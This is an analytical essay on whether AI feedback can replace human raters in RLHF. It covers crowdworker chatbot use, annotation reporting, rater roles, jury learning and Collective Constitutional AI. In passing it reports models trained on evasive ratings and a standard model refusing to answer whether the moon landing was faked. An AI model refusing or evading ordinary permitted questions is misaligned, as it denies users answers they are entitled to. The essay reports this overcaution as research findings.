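Workers paid by the task can also save time by letting a chatbot do the work. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. Using keystroke data and an AI-text detector, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

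Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that about 30% of workers there used a language model. In a second experiment, they asked some workers not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. Estimated use was 15.9% in this group and 27.6% among workers with no restrictions. Workers' own reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whose summaries showed the clearest signs of AI use admitted it when asked afterwards.

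The AI-written summaries kept more of the important keywords, 40.1% compared with 31.2% for human ones, but they were also more alike. A developer who only wants good summaries might be content. One who wants to know what people prefer would be paying human prices for a model's opinion, and might get a false picture of how well models match people. If a model agrees with unaided raters 70% of the time, but 30% of the raters secretly copy its answers, measured agreement rises to

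$$0.7 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.79$$

The model would look like a better substitute for people because it had already replaced some of them.

Neither study varied pay, so they don't show that low wages cause workers to use chatbots. Writing a summary also takes much longer than choosing between two answers, so preference raters save less time by using a chatbot. Scale AI and Translated, which supplied the raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), still took several measures to stop them from using language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests that language models may improve labels when annotators use them openly, but the developer then needs to know which judgments people made themselves.

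### Labels without a history

Researchers could learn more from existing datasets if papers described how people made the labels. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined 74 papers that used new human labels to train programs to classify tweets. About 24% didn't say who the labelers were, and 85% gave no details of any training the labelers received. None of the 11 papers that used crowdworkers reported how much the workers were paid.

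Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to examine 2,667 labeling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. They left out more when annotators were evaluating a model's answers than when annotators were building a dataset. Reporting improved over the period. Raters may have been trained even if a paper doesn't mention it, but when such a paper reports low agreement, readers can't tell whether the raters had a fair chance to agree.

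### An experiment that could settle it

Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study of how raters' motivation affects the quality of RLHF labels. Existing experiments suggest that instructions and tools matter a lot and that pay alone matters less. They don't show that low-paid, hurried work has created the case for automation.

Researchers could test directly whether the job causes poor ratings by randomly assigning 400 raters to eight versions of it. The versions would vary the pay (low or high), the time limit (tight or generous) and the preparation (brief instructions, or proper training with someone to answer questions). Each rater would judge 200 pairs of answers, producing 80,000 labels in total. At an average of $2 per label, these would cost $160,000, about a third of the price Lambert gives for a small commercial contract.

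Some pairs would contain a planted error, to catch careless reading. Raters would judge other pairs again two weeks later, to show who had no settled opinion, and would explain a few choices so that researchers could see how they had understood the instructions. A model judge would label the same pairs. The researchers would then train a reward model on each set of labels, since research cited in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) found that noisy or reversed labels can badly damage training. They should also compare the sets at equal cost, giving the better-paid groups fewer labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a small version of this approach. Researchers trained people to judge moves in a simple grid game, then examined the reward functions learned from their choices.

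If better working conditions removed most of the model's advantage over human raters, earlier comparisons would have reflected the raters' conditions as much as their ability. If the advantage remained, developers would have a much stronger case for using the model on those tasks. Raters might also become more consistent with themselves while still disagreeing with each other. That disagreement would probably reflect taste or values, and a developer who switched to a model judge would be favoring some raters' views over others'.

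## Whether people's feedback has authority that a model's lacks

When raters disagree because their values differ, somebody has to decide whose view the model will follow. Some critics of automation hold that the people a system affects have a right to share in that decision, and that no model can exercise it for them. If these critics are right, at least some labels are worth more than the information they carry, which contradicts the first premise of the replacement argument. Knowing what the rater was supposed to do helps identify those labels.

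### Three jobs that look alike

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater's judgment can have: extension, evidence and authority. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a popular song that contains a slur. One answer prints the slur and the other masks it.

If the rater's role is to extend the designers' judgment, she answers as they would if they had time to look at every case. So if the company prefers masked lyrics, a rater who chooses the full lyrics has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule her.

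If her role is to provide evidence, she tells the designers something they don't already know. She needs relevant knowledge if the question is factual, such as whether the lyrics are accurate. If the question is what a community thinks, such as how many people would find the slur offensive, she only needs to belong to a representative sample or know the community well. Designers who ignore good evidence are unreasonable, but they haven't taken a decision away from anyone.

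If a rater's role is to exercise authority, she has a right to help settle the question. Her choice gives the designers a reason to act on it even if they disagree or the question has no correct answer. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority, but he thinks a group could if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers have agreed to follow its decisions. He argues that the company can still set up the group and write its instructions, just as governments create independent agencies and then leave them to decide.

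Each role calls for a different way of running the project:

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels | Take the majority and treat dissent as error |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | See how far raters agree | Usually take the majority |
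| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement, since disagreement is part of the answer | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement, since members may decide differently | Use a fair voting rule |

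Suppose six of ten raters would print the slur and four would mask it. If raters are an extension of the designers, designers who prefer masking can throw out the six labels. If raters are evidence of a community's views, the finding is that 60% would print the slur, not just that printing won. If raters have authority, printing wins by majority vote, but a fair rule might give the four dissenters' votes more weight if they all belong to the group that the slur insults.

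Coyne recommends matching the role to the question. Extension suits questions about a chatbot's tone, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Evidence suits questions about the dose of a drug. His example for authority is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but he thinks refusing to say raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

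On this account, most labels involve no authority. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 7.7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinionated content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. Even if people have a right to decide such cases, a developer could automate most of the rest without infringing that right.

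### How three projects chose their raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their labels and an average score of 6, though they didn't apply these cutoffs rigidly.

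The raters' feedback here extends the researchers' own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". On the researchers' instructions, raters put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The researchers also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech, which suggests that the researchers treated people's judgments as evidence. Coyne thinks this question conflicts with scoring candidates on their agreement with the researchers. A Bangladeshi candidate might recognize an insult that the researchers missed, and would then lose points for disagreeing with them.

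Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in its early RLHF work. Its researchers wrote that they let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". They picked raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne reads this as evidence, because the raters' judgments were meant to be independent of the designers'.

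In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) read the same sentence more critically, as a reluctance to say what acceptable behavior is. They expect this reluctance to produce inconsistent labels and weaker ethical standards. Both readings are plausible. The raters' independence makes their evidence more valuable, but it also means that nobody has decided what "harmless" should mean.

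Anthropic's raters had rewarded evasive answers, so the company next had a model judge harmlessness from written principles. This shows that the raters didn't have authority. The change was a sensible correction if their ratings were evidence from a biased source, but if the raters had been entitled to decide what counted as harmless, the company would have been removing them because it disliked their decisions.

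Coyne's main example of authority is the system for detecting toxic comments in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022). A moderator describes who should fill a jury's twelve seats, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The system has learned how individual people rate comments from a dataset of 107,620 comments labeled by 17,280 annotators. To judge a new comment, it fills the seats with annotators who match the moderator's description and predicts each one's rating. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same composition and takes the median verdict.

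Sixteen moderators from Discord and Reddit composed usable juries. Compared with the original dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. On average, 13.6% of the juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2% for the others.

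Coyne counts this as authority because the system gives weight to jurors for who they are. But the system fits his own conditions poorly, because the moderator picks the jury and no juror ever sees the comment. The "jurors" are people who once rated other comments for a research dataset. The moderator holds the power, even though the jurors' views have influence. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organizations publish the composition of their juries so that others can challenge it, which would at least show how moderators use that power.

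### A perfect copy of every rater

On a scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions were off by an average of 0.62 from the ratings of the jurors the moderators had chosen, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. If a free model could instead reproduce exactly the label that every rater would give today, what would a developer lose by using it in place of the raters?

If the raters' role is to apply the designers' judgments to many cases, the developer loses nothing by replacing them with a model that applies those judgments just as they did. A model that copied the designers themselves would be even better.

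If people's feedback matters only as evidence of their views, replacing them with a model that copies their answers exactly loses nothing until those views change. If 60% of a community finds a word offensive today and 30% does in five years, the copy will still report 60%. Real models also don't match the raters exactly to begin with. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites research in which people's preferences varied substantially more than the answers of various language models. If we assume the copy changes whenever people do, no evidence is lost, but the developer could confirm this only by asking people again.

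If people's feedback has authority, replacing it with a model's is an immediate loss, because the people no longer decide. Suppose a government had a perfect forecast of every ballot, canceled the election and installed the predicted winner. The same candidate would take office, but the result would depend on whoever runs the forecast and chooses to respect it, rather than on what voters do. Voters would also lose the chance to hear an argument on the last day and vote in a way no one expected. Raters change their answers too, as the tests of repeated questions showed. If their answers are treated only as evidence, these changes are mostly noise, but someone with a right to decide is generally free to change her mind.

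Someone who cares only about results will reply that replacing people's feedback with an accurate forecast of it does no harm. The disagreement is over whether taking part in a decision matters apart from the outcome. Even people who care only about the outcome have a practical reason to hesitate, because no real model predicts people perfectly and its owner can alter it.

### The argument from legitimacy

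Critics who think that taking part does matter can argue as follows:

1. Rules that affect the public need the public's say.
2. A prediction of someone's choice is not that person's choice.
3. So a developer can't give the public its say by predicting its feedback.

To apply this to chatbots, they must also hold that the way a widely used model answers contested questions works like a rule. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) supports them by separating legitimacy from alignment. Legitimacy concerns "by what right" someone sets a system's objectives, and whether the people who live under the system accept that authority as justified. The paper uses social media as a warning that platforms can be useful and still provoke a political backlash.

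If legitimacy is defined as public acceptance, predicted feedback could be legitimate even though the second premise is true, because a survey might find that people are happy to let a model predict their votes. The critics therefore need a stronger idea of legitimacy, on which people have a right to take part whether or not they would miss doing so.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine the case for the first premise and think the version based on coercion is the most promising. If a shopping assistant's designers have made it refuse to buy meat, but you can easily use another assistant or walk to a shop, nobody has coerced you, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce you. But if everyone has to use that assistant to shop, its designers have restricted your freedom through it.

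According to Steingrüber and Baum, someone who wants the public to decide a model's rules must show four things: that the rules can coerce users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that leaving the rules to experts could not solve the problem. Each claim is open to challenge. People who are too uncertain about morality to trust experts must still be confident that coercion is wrong. The voting rules need a justification too, and some people may reasonably reject them. Principles that everyone accepts may be too thin to guide a model. And experts could prevent coercion without a vote by ensuring that people can choose among models with different rules.

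A democratic process might also produce worse rules. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, and that the legitimacy of a process is distinct from the quality of its results. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public input, at least for some uses.

The first premise is therefore strongest where people can't easily switch to an alternative. Automated feedback could make such cases more common. If competing developers train their models with the same model judge, their products may refuse the same requests, and switching would help users less.

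### How much authority is there to lose?

Critics of the argument can point out that today's raters don't represent the public. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a demographic survey, about half of the total, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Because of cost, most comparisons were labeled by only one person each. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that their raters, their customers or they themselves are the right source of preferences. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* says more bluntly that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" follows whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget.

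Raters also have little power, because vendors can easily drop them. The public can't hold raters to account because, as Lodoen and Orchard note, users have no way of knowing who the raters are.

A developer could improve the sample of raters. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses sortition, the selection of citizens by lot, with quotas that make the panel resemble the population. Its method can also keep the existing raters and weight their labels differently. The paper concedes that demographic resemblance isn't full democratic legitimacy, because quotas are only a rough guide to people's values. Coyne's other condition is also unmet if the developer can ignore the panel. There may also be legal obstacles, since OpenAI's researchers said the law prevented them from hiring contractors by demographic criteria.

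This objection refutes the claim that replacing today's raters takes a decision away from the public, because the public never had it. But it doesn't refute the argument's conclusion, because a company that wanted to give the public a say would still have to ask people, and it could do so whether or not it kept its existing raters.

### Reading the rules

A published constitution may also serve the public better than human labels do. Anthropic wrote one partly for transparency, and Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, considers written principles easier for the public to debate than crowdworkers' opaque choices.

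People who can read a rule may still not know how a model applies it. In 2025, *C3AI* reported that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. A principle that calls for objectivity could have almost no effect, or a much larger one than its writers intended. Being able to criticize a rule also doesn't give people a say in it if the company is free to ignore the criticism.

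Another reply is that although a prediction isn't a choice, the public doesn't have to make every choice itself. Legislators pass laws, and judges apply them to cases that nobody foresaw. People could likewise choose a model's principles and authorize another model to apply them. Steingrüber and Baum make the related point that either experts or the public could decide what goes into a constitution or a set of preference labels, so the choice between people and models as labelers doesn't settle who sets the rules.

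### Collective Constitutional AI

Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, have tried this. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such participants had given poor data in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website for large-scale deliberation, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could then add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

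The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution couldn't bring about, which left 275 statements. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{group-aware consensus} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

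The lowest score among the statements in the constitution was 0.723. A statement that 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agreed with would score 0.665 and fail, while one with 85% and 86% agreement would score 0.731 and pass. If the larger group were twice the size of the smaller one, the first statement would have more support overall, about 87% compared with 85%. The formula keeps the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but the researchers chose it, and a simple count would have favored the first statement.

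The researchers also chose the cutoff, taking the 95 most widely accepted ideas from the public because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Then they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behavior, while Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid.

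The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human evaluators saw no significant difference in helpfulness. They rated the standard model slightly more harmless, by a barely significant margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The public model also explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the standard model refused to answer.

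One result shows why predicting people's opinions can't replace asking them what they want. On a test based on American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the standard model's across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, so training the model to match their political views would have made it worse at following their instructions.

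A developer who holds the cost view and measures only knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness would have no reason to consult 1,002 people, since the two models score almost the same on all three. Measuring bias too would give the developer a reason to consult them, but that reason still wouldn't include the participants' right to a say.

### Did the participants decide anything?

The participants had real influence on the text, which a model then used to make the harmlessness comparisons. This is good evidence that public input and automated labels are compatible, but weaker evidence that the participants had authority.

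The researchers decided who counted as the public, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and ruled some contributions out of scope. They disclosed these choices and tried to make them neutral. More seriously, participants never said what should happen when two principles conflict. Respecting others and giving full, honest information lead to different answers about the song lyrics, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model. They had no direct measure of whether the model followed the constitution. The helpfulness labels for both models came from existing human feedback data, not from the participants.

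Coyne would also ask whether Anthropic had agreed to follow the result. Anthropic's 2026 constitution lists no public panel among its authors. Huang and colleagues are careful about invoking democratic legitimacy and avoid claiming that their participants speak for the American public.

Some of these gaps have practical remedies. Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants deliberate together and judge particular cases as well as principles, and Caputo recommends combining rules with decided cases, as courts do. A developer could bring a panel back, show it 200 pairs of answers on which the principles conflict, and commit to adopting its verdicts. If the panel overruled the model judge on 40 pairs, those verdicts would serve as precedents and give the developer a good idea of where the constitution was unclear.

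Such a panel would bring back human feedback, but far less of it than RLHF usually needs. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports paying for a few human decisions that the company has promised to respect, but gives little support to buying tens of thousands of labels from contractors whom the company can overrule.

### Who answers for the result

The phrase "human feedback" can suggest that people have approved a model's behavior. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and its developer defends it by saying that human raters preferred such answers. If the developer chose those raters because they agreed with its staff, told them what to value and could discard any label, the developer's judgment produced the answer. Coyne calls it "responsibility laundering" when a company advertises its raters as independent experts or representatives while controlling what they say. This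 seems to shift blame to the raters, although the designers still deserve most of it.

By this standard, InstructGPT's researchers did well because they said whose preferences they were following. Really transferring authority also carries a risk. Coyne notes that extension leaves responsibility with the developer, which may be desirable if the alternative is that nobody answers for harm. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use juries to avoid taking a position and to escape blame, and insist that the organization that deploys a classifier remains accountable for it. A company that points to its constitution or model judge should remain accountable too.

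Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that the choice between people and models matters as much as both sides assume. They accept that both kinds of feedback have improved language models, but call them "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. One reason is that comparing two answers selects the less harmful one, even if both are harmful. Another is that "helpful" leaves open who benefits, since a system can help one person and hurt another, or work well only for speakers of widely used languages. They also cite the engineer Nancy Leveson's "curse of flexibility", the idea that software can do so many things that nobody manages to specify what it should and shouldn't do. She considers this a root cause of many serious accidents.

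The first problem has a partial solution, because a developer can let raters reject both answers. The others are harder to fix by changing the labels. Raters who compare two answers can't decide whether a company should offer its chatbot to children, or to a hospital that has no one to check its advice. Even a representative panel with complete authority over a model's answers would have no say in where the company sells it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such organizational and governance decisions.
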